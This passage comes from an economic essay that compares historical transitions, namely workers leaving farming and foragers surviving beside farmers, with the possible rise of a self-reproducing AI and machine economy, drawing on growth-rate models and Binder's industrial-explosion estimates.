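| United States | 1850 | 1900 | early 1930s | 50 | just over 30 |
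| Japan | 1913 | 1955 | 1969 | 42 | 14 |
| South Korea | 1964 | 1977 | 1988 | 13 | 11 |
| China | 1991 | 2008 | not by 2024 | 17 | more than 16 |

Later industrialisers generally moved faster. Farming's share of workers fell from 60 to 20 per cent 2.5 to 3 times as fast in the United States as in Britain, and more than three times as fast in South Korea as in the United States. China is an exception. Its share was about 22 per cent in 2024, according to official figures. At the 3.2 per cent annual rate of decline that Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimate, it would reach 20 per cent around 2027, about 36 years after it stood at 60 per cent.

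The British dates are the least certain. *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) covers both sexes, but it has no direct figures for women's occupations in the eighteenth century and applies the pattern of 1813–20 instead. *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024) counts only men, using wills and probate inventories and correcting for farmers being 20 times as likely as labourers to leave one. The dates at which farming's share of workers reaches 40 per cent in the two series are more than a century apart. The share of men working in farming levelled off at about 43 per cent between 1761 and the early nineteenth century, so a small difference in the estimates changes the date a great deal.

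The other rows have weaknesses too. Our World in Data's *Historical Employment and Output by Sector* (2017) joins several sources into one series, and leaves out American employment before 1840 because there are no matching figures for manufacturing or services. Japan held its first modern census in 1920, so its date for 60 per cent relies on historians' estimates. Japan's slow first stage also includes the 1940s, when war drove many city dwellers back to the land. China's recorded employment had been growing by about 3 per cent a year, then jumped by about 17 per cent in 1990. Hu (2023), in *Labor Migration Out of Agriculture in Today's World*, treats the jump as a statistical error.

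Because all five countries industrialised, their workers left farming faster than those of latecomers in general. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's estimates, based on data since 1991, imply that farming's share of workers halves every 45 years in India and only about every hundred years in Ethiopia. The share rose in Angola, Botswana, Ecuador and several other countries. The speed also differed among rich countries. France and the United States had similar farming shares around 1900, but by 1954 the share was 26 per cent in France and 9 per cent in the United States.

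Hu reports that the share of workers in farming worldwide fell from 43 per cent in 1991 to 27 per cent in 2020, and calculates that this is almost four times the average pace since 1700. The comparison is based on an assumed share of 80 per cent in 1700. The average also includes long periods when most countries had hardly begun to industrialise, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much faster workers now leave farming in any one country.

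### The growth gap behind the dates

When farming's share falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the ratio of other workers to farm workers rises from 2:3 to 4:1, a sixfold increase. The share formula turns this into a growth gap:

growth gap = ln 6 / years taken

The gap between the growth rates of the two workforces is 2.2 percentage points a year for the United States, which took about 82 years, and 7.5 points for South Korea. To get the gap in output growth, a forecaster has to add the difference in the growth of value added per worker, which can be positive or negative.

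Broadberry and colleagues' figures for Britain show how much this matters.

| | 1700 | 1759 | 1801 | 1851 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming's share of workers | 37.6% | 36.0% | 30.8% | 23.5% |
| Farming's share of output, in money | 26.0% | 27.5% | 30.8% | 19.7% |
| Income per farm worker, average worker = 100 | 69 | 76 | 100 | 84 |

Farming's share of output equals its share of workers multiplied by the income of a farm worker relative to that of the average worker. During the eighteenth century workers left farming, yet its share of output rose, because food became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Anyone who looked only at output shares in 1801 would have thought that the takeover had reversed. Over a longer period farming's share fell, from 45 per cent of English output in 1381 to 39 per cent in 1522.

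Between 1700 and 1851, the rest of the economy outgrew farming by about 0.45 points in workers, about 0.7 in real output (valued at 1700 prices), and only 0.24 in money value. Output per worker grew faster outside farming, which made the gap wider in real output than in workers, but rising food prices more than offset this in money value.

Employment can also understate a new sector's growth when that sector mechanises. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, finds that 43 per cent of men already worked in manufacturing and construction in 1701, and that this share hardly changed until after 1900. Before 1750, most of these men used hand tools, and industry could increase its share of output only by employing a larger share of men. Factories made it possible to do so without that increase in employment. Shaw-Taylor (2026), in *The occupational structure of Britain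 c.1379-1911*, reports that workers moved mainly from farming into services during the Industrial Revolution. Counting industrial workers would therefore have missed most of industry's growth, just as counting data-centre workers would miss most of AI's.

### Engel's law

As people become richer, they spend a smaller fraction of their income on food, a pattern known as Engel's law. Demand for food therefore grows more slowly than income, so farming can shrink as a share of the economy even while farmers produce more.

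In a country that feeds itself, the effect on employment follows from a simple identity:

yearly fall in farming's share of workers = growth of output per farm worker − growth of food output per worker in the whole economy

Suppose incomes and farm productivity both grow by 2 per cent a year, and people raise their food consumption by half a per cent for every 1 per cent of extra income. Food output per worker across the whole economy then grows by 1 per cent a year, so farming's share of workers falls by 1 per cent a year and halves in about 70 years. If incomes and farm productivity grow by 6 per cent instead, the share halves in about 23 years. Latecomers could grow that fast because they adopted seeds, fertilisers and machines that other countries had already developed, which helps explain why their workers left farming faster.

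Britain is an extreme example of weak demand for food. In Broadberry and colleagues' figures, total output per head more than doubled between 1700 and 1851, while farm output per head rose by only 3 or 4 per cent. Engel's law explains only part of this gap, because food had also become relatively expensive and, by the 1840s, Britain was importing some of its grain.

### The food problem

Engel's law explains why workers become free to leave farming as a country gets richer. A poor country faces an earlier obstacle, since it has to feed everyone before many workers can leave at all. In 2002 the economists Douglas Gollin, Stephen Parente and Richard Rogerson built a growth model on this requirement. Each person needs a fixed amount of food, and in the simplest version wants no more than that. The share of workers who must farm is then

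farming's share of workers = food needed per worker / food produced per farm worker

If one farmer's output supports 1.67 workers, including the farmer, 60 per cent of workers must farm. For the share to fall to 20 per cent, each farmer must support five workers, so output per farmer must triple. In this model, low farm productivity can delay industrialisation for a very long time, however good the available factory technology.

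Tripling output over Britain's two centuries requires farm productivity to grow by about 0.5 per cent a year, close to the 0.55 per cent that Broadberry and colleagues estimate for 1700–1851. Tripling it in South Korea's 24 years would have required 4.7 per cent a year. South Korea needed less because it imported a growing share of its grain.

The obstacle also appears in older English records. Shaw-Taylor reports that in 1597–98, when about 64 per cent of men farmed, famine killed one to two per cent of England's population. In the 1690s terrible weather reduced harvests in Scotland, France and England. About a tenth of the population died in Scotland and France, but apparently nobody starved in England, where fewer than half of men farmed by then.

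China shows what can happen when workers leave before farms can spare them. According to Hu (2014), in *On the Shoulders of W. Arthur Lewis*, the government's drive to industrialise in 1958 cut the farm workforce by 38 million people that year, nearly a fifth. Farming's share of workers fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Grain output per head dropped from 302 kilograms in 1957 to 207 in 1961, millions of people died, and by 1962 farming's share was back at 82 per cent. Hu blames the speed at which workers left. Forced collectivisation and the state's seizure of grain also did great damage, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm speed did by itself.

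### Machinery, trade and the cost of moving

Tractors and harvesters push workers out of farming by letting fewer farmers grow the same food, while better machines in factories draw them away by raising wages there. But productive factories need fewer workers for a given output. If farms and factories both mechanise quickly, the people who leave the land have to find work in services, as many did in Britain.

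Trade changes how many farmers a country needs. A country that imports half its food needs only about half as many, while a food exporter needs more. England became a net exporter of grain in the early eighteenth century, so some of its farmers were growing food for people abroad. The world as a whole can't import food, which is one reason not to expect global farm employment to fall as fast as South Korea's did.

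Moving is also difficult, because a farmer who takes a factory job may have to sell land, leave relatives, find housing and learn a trade. The earnings gap suggests that these obstacles are large. Hu cites an estimate by Gollin, Lagakos and Waugh that in a typical country, workers outside farming produce about twice as much value as farm workers, even after many adjustments to the data. *The Role of Micro Data in Understanding Structural Transformation* (Lagakos and Shu, 2023) summarises research that traces poor countries' low output per worker to unproductive farms combined with a large farm workforce. Part of the gap may also reflect skills, since the people who leave may be those with the most to gain from other work.

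### How much of the shift came from young people

The share of a country's workers in farming can fall because farmers change jobs, or because young people never become farmers and old farmers retire. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (2021), Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo separate the two using repeated censuses and surveys of men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries. For each country, they measure how farm employment changed over time within the same birth cohort and how it differed between cohorts in the same year.

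In Brazil, men of every generation left farming during their working lives. In Indonesia there was no steady movement within generations, and farming shrank mainly because each new generation contained fewer farmers. The table shows the averages.

| Countries | Yearly fall in farming's share | Part due to new generations | Same, allowing for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 | 2.11% | 56% | 38% |
| High income | 3.41% | 59% | 59% |
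| Middle income | 2.19% | 56% | 27% |
| Low income | 1.41% | 55% | 34% |

The last column adjusts for the possibility that older men find it harder to move. Without that adjustment, a 55-year-old who is stuck on a farm makes his generation look unusually attached to farming. The adjustment greatly lowers the contribution of new generations in poorer countries but not in rich ones, which suggests that barriers to moving later in life are higher in poorer countries. To separate age from generation, Porzio and colleagues must assume that age makes no difference at the start of a career. They also leave out women, so the result may not hold for the whole workforce.

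Schooling appears to explain much of the difference between generations. Each extra year of a generation's average schooling goes with a farming share about 10 per cent lower. This might be because people study longer when they expect good jobs outside farming, so Porzio and colleagues also looked at 33 school reforms and 77 political events. Children's schooling stopped improving during Mozambique's war of independence, from 1964 to 1975, and the generation affected was more likely to farm as adults than the earlier trend implied. In Indonesia, the generations that benefited most from a school-building programme were less likely to farm.

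If prices and wages had stayed the same, the growing skills of new generations would account for about 40 per cent of the movement out of farming. But when fewer people are willing to farm, farm wages and food prices rise, which keeps some people in farming who would otherwise have left. This reduces the share to about 20 per cent. Porzio and colleagues attribute about half of the growth in skills to changes in the demand for labour, so schooling is partly a result of structural transformation as well as a cause.

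If nobody switches jobs, the length of a career limits how fast farming's share of workers can fall. Suppose working lives last 40 years, the workforce is constant in size and evenly spread by age, and no new workers go into farming. Farming's share would then take about 27 years to fall from 60 to 20 per cent. South Korea took 24 years, partly because more people were entering its workforce than retiring from it. A much faster fall requires many people to change occupation in mid-career.

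### Which brakes apply to a sector that builds its own workers

Even South Korea's pace is slow beside AI's recent growth. If the AI sector started at 0.8 per cent of GDP and its money value outgrew the rest of the economy by 7.5 points a year, it would take about 65 years to reach half of GDP. In 2025 the growth gap for Korinek and McKelvey's AI island was about 85 points. Whether a gap close to that size can last depends partly on which of the things that slowed the shift out of farming also slow AI.

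The time it takes a new generation to grow up, the need for schooling and the cost of moving don't limit the supply of AI workers, because a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. They do still limit how quickly the people AI displaces can change jobs. If the AI sector overtook the rest of the economy within ten years, about a quarter of a working life, most of the adjustment would fall on people who already had careers. Their difficulty changing jobs need not slow the AI sector, except where it needs them as electricians, builders or engineers.

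The food problem applies only in part to AI. The sector can add AI workers without taking people from farms, and those workers need no food. But the industries that supply their electricity and equipment may need many more people, and the old economy can spare those people only if it can still meet essential needs. Machinery would ease this constraint if AI also raised productivity in farming, building and power supply. Trade helps individual countries, which can import chips or buy AI services abroad, but it can't relieve a worldwide shortage.

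Demand still limits the sector's growth, however the sector gets its workers. Engel's law helped industry because people spent most of their extra income on things other than food. It would work against AI if people, as they grew richer, wanted only a little more of what AI produces and spent the rest of their extra income on housing, land or the company of other people. This effect of rising income is separate from how easily AI can replace other products when its price falls. Even if AI became very cheap and replaced every rival service, its share of spending could shrink once customers had as much of it as they wanted.

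## Estimating how long older ways of living survive beside newer ones

Farming still employs about a quarter of the world's workers, more than two centuries after industry began to outgrow it. Far fewer people still live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, about 10,000 years after farming began. Estimates of how long an old economy survives depend partly on whether forecasters measure its share of output, its absolute size or its people's living standards.

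### Share, size and living standards

As in Mokyr's example, an old economy's output can keep growing while its share falls, even if the share falls almost to nothing. Suppose the new sector starts with 1 per cent of output and grows by 25 per cent a year, while the old economy grows by 2 per cent. After about 45 years the old economy's share has fallen from 99 per cent to 1 per cent and is still falling, but its output is 2.4 times as large as at the start. With continuous rates, the general formula is

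old economy's growth factor = (rise in r)^(old-economy growth / growth gap)

where r is the new sector's output divided by the old economy's. Here r rises from 1/99 to 99, or 9,801-fold. A faster takeover leaves the old economy less time to grow. If the new sector doubles every year, the old economy's share falls to 1 per cent in 14 years, and its output is then only 31 per cent larger. If the new sector grows by 10 per cent a year, the fall takes 122 years and the old economy's output rises elevenfold.

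Living standards also depend on how many people share the old economy's output and on the prices they pay. In the 45-year example, if that population grows by 0.5 per cent a year, income per head nearly doubles. But rising prices would cancel that gain if people spent a third of their income on housing and energy, and the new sector's demand for land and power made both four times as expensive relative to everything else. The same purchases would then cost twice as much in total.

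### How farming crossed Europe

Farmers from the Aegean and what is now western Turkey began to move into Europe about 8,600 years ago. In *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (2005), Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman compared radiocarbon dates from 735 early farming sites with each site's distance from the Near East. They found that farming advanced 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year and took more than 3,000 years, or about a hundred generations, to reach north-west Europe.

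A simple model of migration gives a similar speed. Farming families at the frontier have many children, who settle a short distance away when they grow up, so the frontier moves at

speed = √(a × m / T) / (1 + a × T / 2)

Here a is the yearly growth rate of a farming population with land to spare, m is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and T is the length of a generation. The midpoints of the ranges that Pinhasi and colleagues take from anthropological studies are 3.2 per cent a year for a, 1,550 square kilometres for m and 32 years for T. These values give a speed of 0.8 kilometres a year.

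A population growing by 3.2 per cent a year doubles in about 22 years, but Hanson estimated that the farming population as a whole doubled every 900 years. Both figures can be right, because growth slowed once farmers had filled the land behind the frontier. Fast growth at the frontier may also help explain how a few farming villages eventually outnumbered the foragers.

Foragers could also have taken up farming, and then their way of living would have disappeared but their families would have survived. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulated both the spread of farmers and the conversion of foragers, and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 early Europeans. In the simulations that matched, fewer than 0.1 per cent of farmers converted a forager to farming each year, and in nearly all couples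 both partners came from the same group. Present-day Europeans get about 10 to 15 per cent of their ancestry from these foragers.

That result is for Europe as a whole and may hide regional differences. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, inferred from how fast farming spread that imitation was the main process in northern Europe, the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea. But LaPolice and colleagues found that realistic rates of learning hardly changed the speed, which makes speed weak evidence of imitation. Jerardino, Fort and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition*, concluded that imitation was the main process in southern Africa.

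### Foragers and farmers at Blätterhöhle

The best-known evidence of long coexistence comes from Blätterhöhle, a cave near Hagen in western Germany. In *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe*, Bollongino, Nehlich and colleagues (2013) studied human remains from the cave. They dated most of them to between about 4000 and 2900 BC, long after farmers reached central Europe around 5500 BC. Carbon, nitrogen and sulphur in the bones, which reflect diet, separated the remains from this period into two groups. One group had eaten mainly grazing animals, probably livestock, and the other had eaten large amounts of freshwater fish.

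All the fish eaters carried maternal DNA typical of Europe's earlier foragers, while the other group carried a mixture of forager and farmer lineages. Bollongino and colleagues concluded that two communities with separate diets buried their dead in the same cave about 2,000 years after farming arrived in the region.

The evidence comes from fewer people than it first seemed. *Parallel palaeogenomic transects reveal complex genetic history of early European farmers* (Lipson, Szécsényi-Nagy and colleagues, 2017) reports DNA sequencing which showed that 17 of the later bones came from only four individuals. Only one of the four was a fish eater, and about 27 per cent of that person's ancestry came from farmers. The earlier study had missed the farmer ancestry because it relied on maternal DNA, which traces only one line of descent.

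In *Jäger-Sammler-Fischer im Neolithikum*, four of the original researchers, Orschiedt, Bollongino, Nehlich and Burger, count at least seven people among the later remains. They also explain that eating a lot of fish makes a bone's radiocarbon date too old, here by roughly 400 years, so the fish eaters lived even longer after farming arrived than their dates suggest. It remains unclear whether their ancestors were local foragers or people who had moved inland from the Baltic coast. Hofmann, Peeters and Meyer point out that the finds don't necessarily mean foragers had lived in the area continuously.

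The remains are therefore good evidence that some people near Hagen still lived largely on wild fish 2,000 years after farming arrived, but not that a single foraging community lasted all that time. Such long survival is plausible, though, because *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports foragers with no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BC, more than a thousand years after farmers reached central Europe.

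### The Rhine–Meuse wetlands and Gotland

A larger study has since found a whole region where the older population lasted. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, analysed DNA from 112 people who lived in and around the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Forager ancestry generally fell below 30 per cent elsewhere in central and western Europe when farming arrived, but in these wetlands it stayed near 50 per cent for about 3,000 years longer.

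The first farmers had little use for the wetlands because their methods suited dry, fertile soils. The people who already lived there kept hunting and fishing and added a little farming. Olalde and colleagues could trace the male line of 43 men, and all of them descended from foragers, but 50 of 71 maternal lines came from farmers. Women from farming communities had evidently joined the wetland groups, and they may have brought farming skills with them. Bollongino and colleagues had noted that in modern cases farming women rarely join such groups, because they usually see it as a loss of status.

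The wetlands protected their inhabitants only for a time. Farming there intensified from about 3000 BC, when people began to use a simple plough. Around 2500 BC a new population associated with a pottery style called Bell Beaker arrived and replaced 82 to 87 per cent of the region's ancestry.

On the Swedish island of Gotland, the newer way of living, farming, disappeared first. Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers*, studied farmers and coastal foragers who shared the island for more than 500 years, from about 3300 to 2800 BC. They found only limited signs of recent mixing between the two groups. After about 2700 BC, only the foragers' culture remained. They also detected plague bacteria in one farmer and one forager, but two cases are too few to establish whether plague contributed to the farmers'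 disappearance.

### How much competition foragers could withstand

Foragers and farmers can live side by side for a long time if they mostly use different resources. Ecologists often describe such competition with the Lotka–Volterra model, in which

long-run number of foragers = number the land supports without farmers − overlap × number of farmers

The overlap measures how much each farmer reduces what is available to foragers. Suppose an area could support 100 foragers if there were no farmers, and 500 farmers move in. In the long run, 50 foragers remain if the overlap is 0.1, and none remain if it is 0.2. If the number of farmers later doubles to 1,000, even an overlap of 0.1 eliminates the foragers. A newcomer can therefore displace the old economy by becoming numerous enough, even if it competes for only a small part of what the old economy needs.

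*Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations with the genomes of 67 people. It estimated that farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers and that the overlap was about 0.2. In the simple formula, these values are almost exactly at the point where foragers slowly die out.

This estimate of the overlap isn't independent evidence of long coexistence, because Tsoupas and colleagues rejected every simulation in which foragers vanished before the date of the late forager from Blätterhöhle. Low competition was one of the few ways foragers could survive that long in the simulations.

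They also found that mixing between foragers and farmers increased in each place after farmers arrived, and kept increasing for about 1,750 years, although the plausible range is 50 to 3,400 years. Many foragers' descendants therefore became farmers instead of dying out. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* attributes about 20 per cent of the mixed farming population's ancestry to foragers.

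### Foragers since 1500

Before farming began, all of the world's roughly 4 million people were foragers. The anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore estimated in 1968 that foragers made up 1 per cent of a world population of 350 million in AD 1500, or about 3.5 million people. Their number had hardly changed, even though their share of the population had fallen from 100 to 1 per cent. According to *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*, they still occupied a third of the globe, including all of Australia and most of North America.

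Most of the decline in the number of foragers came after 1500. Lee and DeVore put foragers at 0.001 per cent of the world's 3 billion people in 1960, or about 30,000. Kramer and Codding instead give 1 per cent for the 1960s, which would mean 30 million or more foragers. They probably misdated the figure for 1500.

Present-day counts of foragers vary mainly because researchers disagree about who is one. *Social ties in the Congo Basin* reports about 900,000 foragers in nine Central African countries, although many also get crops from neighbouring farmers. That is about one in 9,000 people worldwide.

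The Hadza of northern Tanzania number about 1,000. *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers* counts about 300 who get most of their calories from wild food. *Oral health in transition* puts the number at about 150 and adds that no population in Africa now lives on wild food alone. It also cites an estimate that 15 per cent of people in Hadza camps choose a more settled life each year. If nobody returned, the camps would lose half their people in just over four years, so many Hadza probably move in both directions.

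A people can also survive after giving up its way of living. The Tharu of Nepal were foragers until the late eighteenth century, when they began gradually turning to farming. *Gut microbiome transition across a lifestyle gradient in Himalaya* puts their current population at about 1.5 million. Hardly any still forage.

### Farming since industry

Farming has lost share much as foraging did, but its output has kept growing. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that farming, forestry and fishing employed 892 million people in 2022, or 26 per cent of the world's workers, down from just over a billion in 2000. The real output of these industries rose by 89 per cent over the same period, but they produced only about 4 per cent of world output in 2022. Their average worker therefore produced about 15 per cent as much value as the average worker in the whole economy. Many farm families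 also have other income, so the gap in living standards is smaller than the gap in output per worker.

Most of the world's farms are still tiny. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini estimated in 2021 that the world had more than 608 million farms and that 84 per cent were smaller than two hectares. These small farms used about 12 per cent of farmland and produced about a third of the world's food. Many survive in poor countries because their owners, who are part of the surplus labour that Lewis described, have few better ways to earn a living.

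In rich countries, small farms depend much more on money from outside the farm. Small family farms make up nearly nine-tenths of American farms but produce less than a fifth of output, according to the US Department of Agriculture, and most of their owners' income comes from other work. Subsidies also help, but they haven't stopped the number of farms from falling. The European Union spends roughly a third of its budget on farming and rural areas, yet Eurostat counted 9.1 million farms there in 2020, down from 14.4 million in 2005. At that rate, the number would halve every 23 years.

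### Conditions of survival and causes of displacement

Older ways of living have lasted longest on land that newcomers did not want. Most present-day foragers live in the Arctic, deserts and tropical rainforests, according to the anthropology textbook CNM. This protection ends when someone finds a use for the land or a method that works there, as happened in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands.

Trade gives newcomers a reason to tolerate their neighbours. In the Philippines and parts of Africa, foragers exchange meat for farmers' starchy crops. Some researchers doubt that people could live in the Congo Basin without those crops, although foragers there spend long periods living only on forest foods. Some anthropologists stress that farmers exploit foragers in this exchange, while others describe the two groups as allies against outsiders.

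Slow transport gave European foragers many generations to adapt or move. The Chepang, Raji and Raute of Nepal had less time, because loggers cleared much of their forest, settlers arrived, and the government built highways. All three groups have now settled in villages.

Disease and force can destroy a population much faster than economic competition. About 5,000 Great Andamanese lived in the Andaman Islands in the Bay of Bengal when Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858. Epidemics and fighting followed, and the Indian census of 1961 counted 19. On nearby North Sentinel Island, foragers still live apart from the rest of the world. They have driven visitors away with arrows, and Indian law now forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles. The law protects them from infection and the loss of their land, but only while India chooses to enforce it.

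### What changes when the newcomers are machines

The same conditions might not protect people as well from a machine economy. Machines don't need fertile soil, solar farms suit deserts, and data centres are easier to cool in the Arctic, so the places that sheltered foragers from farmers might be among the first that machines use. Slow transport would delay robots and power stations, but a company can copy software to another continent in minutes, so distance would do little to protect people who work on computers.

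Trade could also support people less reliably than it supported foragers. Foragers could sell meat, forest products and labour because farmers were short of them. If machines could supply everything people sell, the cost of using machines would cap what people earned, perhaps at too little to pay for land and energy that machines also needed. And if a machine economy needed few workers, people could not join it as easily as foragers joined farming villages.

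People's largest advantage over foragers is that they could own part of the new sector, whereas foragers had no claim on farmers' harvests. In the 45-year example, the new sector ends up producing 99 times as much as the old economy, so a claim to 1 per cent of its output would almost double the total income of people in the old economy. There is little historical evidence on how widely people would share such income, or whether their claims would last once they produced so little of total output. The foragers who held a third of the globe in 1500 lost most of it because the states that took over their land seldom recognised their rights to it.

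## Modelling a machine economy that needs few people

People would live mainly off such claims only if machines produced most of the economy's output. How soon that could happen depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. The machine sector would have to get its first equipment from the old economy, so the simplest model combines the sector's own growth with a steady flow of outside investment.

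### Growth from a small outside investment

Let K be the value of the machine sector's equipment. The sector reinvests everything it produces, so its equipment grows at a continuous rate r. The old economy produces Y a year, which stays constant in this model, and puts a fraction f of it into the machine sector. Then

yearly increase in K = r × K + f × Y

If the sector starts with no equipment, after t years it has

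K = (f × Y / r) × (e^(r × t) − 1)

Let k be the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. Total output has doubled once the machine sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when K = k × Y. Solving for time gives

time until total output doubles = (1 / r) × ln(1 + r × k / f)

Private investment in structures and equipment, including housing, makes up about 13 per cent of American GDP, which is a rough ceiling for f. If r is 0.6 a year and k is 3, total output doubles after 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1 per cent of GDP, output still doubles after 12.5 years. The machine sector receives 1/130 as much money in the second case, but its equipment multiplies 130-fold in about eight years at this growth rate. The smaller investment therefore can't delay the doubling by much more than eight years.

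The growth rate matters more. If r is 0.3 instead of 0.6, doubling takes 6.9 years with the larger investment and 22.7 years with the smaller one.

### The self-reproduction rate

The most detailed attempt to estimate r is *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder, who also wrote the shorter essay for AI Frontiers. Binder has a doctorate in physics and works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

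Binder's method uses input–output tables, together with figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. If a machine economy consumes nothing and grows at a constant rate, then for every product

yearly output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount installed as equipment

The self-reproduction rate is the fastest growth rate at which this equation can hold for all products at once. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it, so economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate.

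Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity, and nothing wears out. Each machine made per year requires half a machine in a factory and 0.2 units of electricity. Each unit of electricity per year requires two machines in a power station. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 50 machines in factories and 40 in power stations. If it adds the 100 new machines to this stock of 90, it grows at a continuous rate of 100/90, or 1.11 a year, and doubles in seven and a half months. If power stations needed twice as many machines per unit of electricity, the rate would fall to 0.77.

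Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017 and including the roads and water systems that firms depend on. If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in 1.1 years. Similar calculations for other rich countries, with less detailed data, give doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years, except in Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder considers unreliable.

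The result is so high mainly because a machine economy could reinvest all its output. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Reinvesting everything would by itself allow 35 per cent growth a year, on Jones and Tonetti's figures for output and depreciation. Binder's figure is probably higher because a machine economy wouldn't need more houses, shops or hospitals. Machinery would rise from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to 20 per cent.

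### What would slow it down

The table shows Binder's doubling times in months. Each row adds another cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Present operating hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Twice as much equipment for mining, oil and gas | 16 | 12 | 7 |
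| Delays in building and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume roughly half of output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots have little effect on the doubling time because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour and works almost continuously would pay for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time at present operating hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The computing estimate is very uncertain, however, because it depends on how much computing would match a human brain. Plausible values for that span a factor of 10,000, so in the worst case computing would cost more than ten times what Binder assumes.

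Poorer ores matter less than they might seem to, because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that copper mines would need about twice as much equipment per ton in an economy five times as large. Oil is a tighter limit, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves.

Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth more than the table suggests. With factories running round the clock, the doubling time rises from 11 months to about 17 with nuclear power or 18 with solar power and batteries, without counting construction delays. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The main estimate of about a year therefore depends on burning fossil fuels or on better technology.

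Delays cost more in a fast-growing economy, because equipment that is still under construction can't produce more equipment. If every new machine takes a fixed time to start working, then

growth = growth without delay × e^(−growth × delay)

A one-year delay would reduce the growth rate from 0.8 to 0.49 a year and lengthen the doubling time from 10 to 17 months. Binder's table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

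Some readers suspected that chip plants, with their long lead times, would hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips would be a small share of equipment costs and that firms could start more plants at once, but Binder had not studied the industry in detail. If every robot needs chips, a shortage could still limit production, even if chips are a small share of the cost.

Consumption slows growth more than anything else in the table, and it depends on what people choose. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

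### Getting there from the present economy

The United States now has too many shops and offices, and too few machine-tool factories, to grow at its self-reproduction rate. Binder modelled how this mix would change, using 71 industries and an imaginary planner who chooses where to invest but cannot reduce anyone's present consumption. In the model, machinery output doubles within months because its present level is tiny compared with what fast growth requires. Energy output grows more slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment.

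Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size. The next table assumes that factories run round the clock.

| Largest share of output reinvested | Average construction delay | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | six months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
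| 30% | six months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

In Binder's main cases, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second about half as long, because by then the economy has built the industries it needs for fast growth. Scrapping old buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses are of little use for building factories.

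This timetable starts when machines can do all the work, and it assumes the planner already knows the best path. Real investors would make mistakes and might wait to see whether the robots worked. But an economy close to full automation would probably have built many of the necessary factories already.

### Faster methods and cheaper power

The calculations so far assume the production methods of 2017, which firms designed around expensive workers and low interest rates. A machine economy could leave out offices and driver's cabs, and build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner. It could also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, since robots would make labour cheap. Binder estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, although several of the estimates extrapolate far beyond present evidence.

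Energy sets a further limit, because power stations take energy to build. The energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into making it, and

maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

Based on the American tables, solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The most recent part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system designed to last one year instead of 25, with thinner panels and less material throughout. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, its payback time is about ten days. After adding the factories that make the system and the delays in building them, Binder finds that it could double in about 16 days.

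That figure applies to energy alone. If energy were free but everything else stayed the same, the doubling time of the whole economy would fall only from about 7 months to 5.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would require equally radical redesigns of those industries, and Binder thinks robots and chips could be harder to speed up than energy. The solar design also relies on a type of panel that nobody yet makes at scale.

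### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar had already sketched a similar process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call the paper a rough research note and divide the process into three stages.

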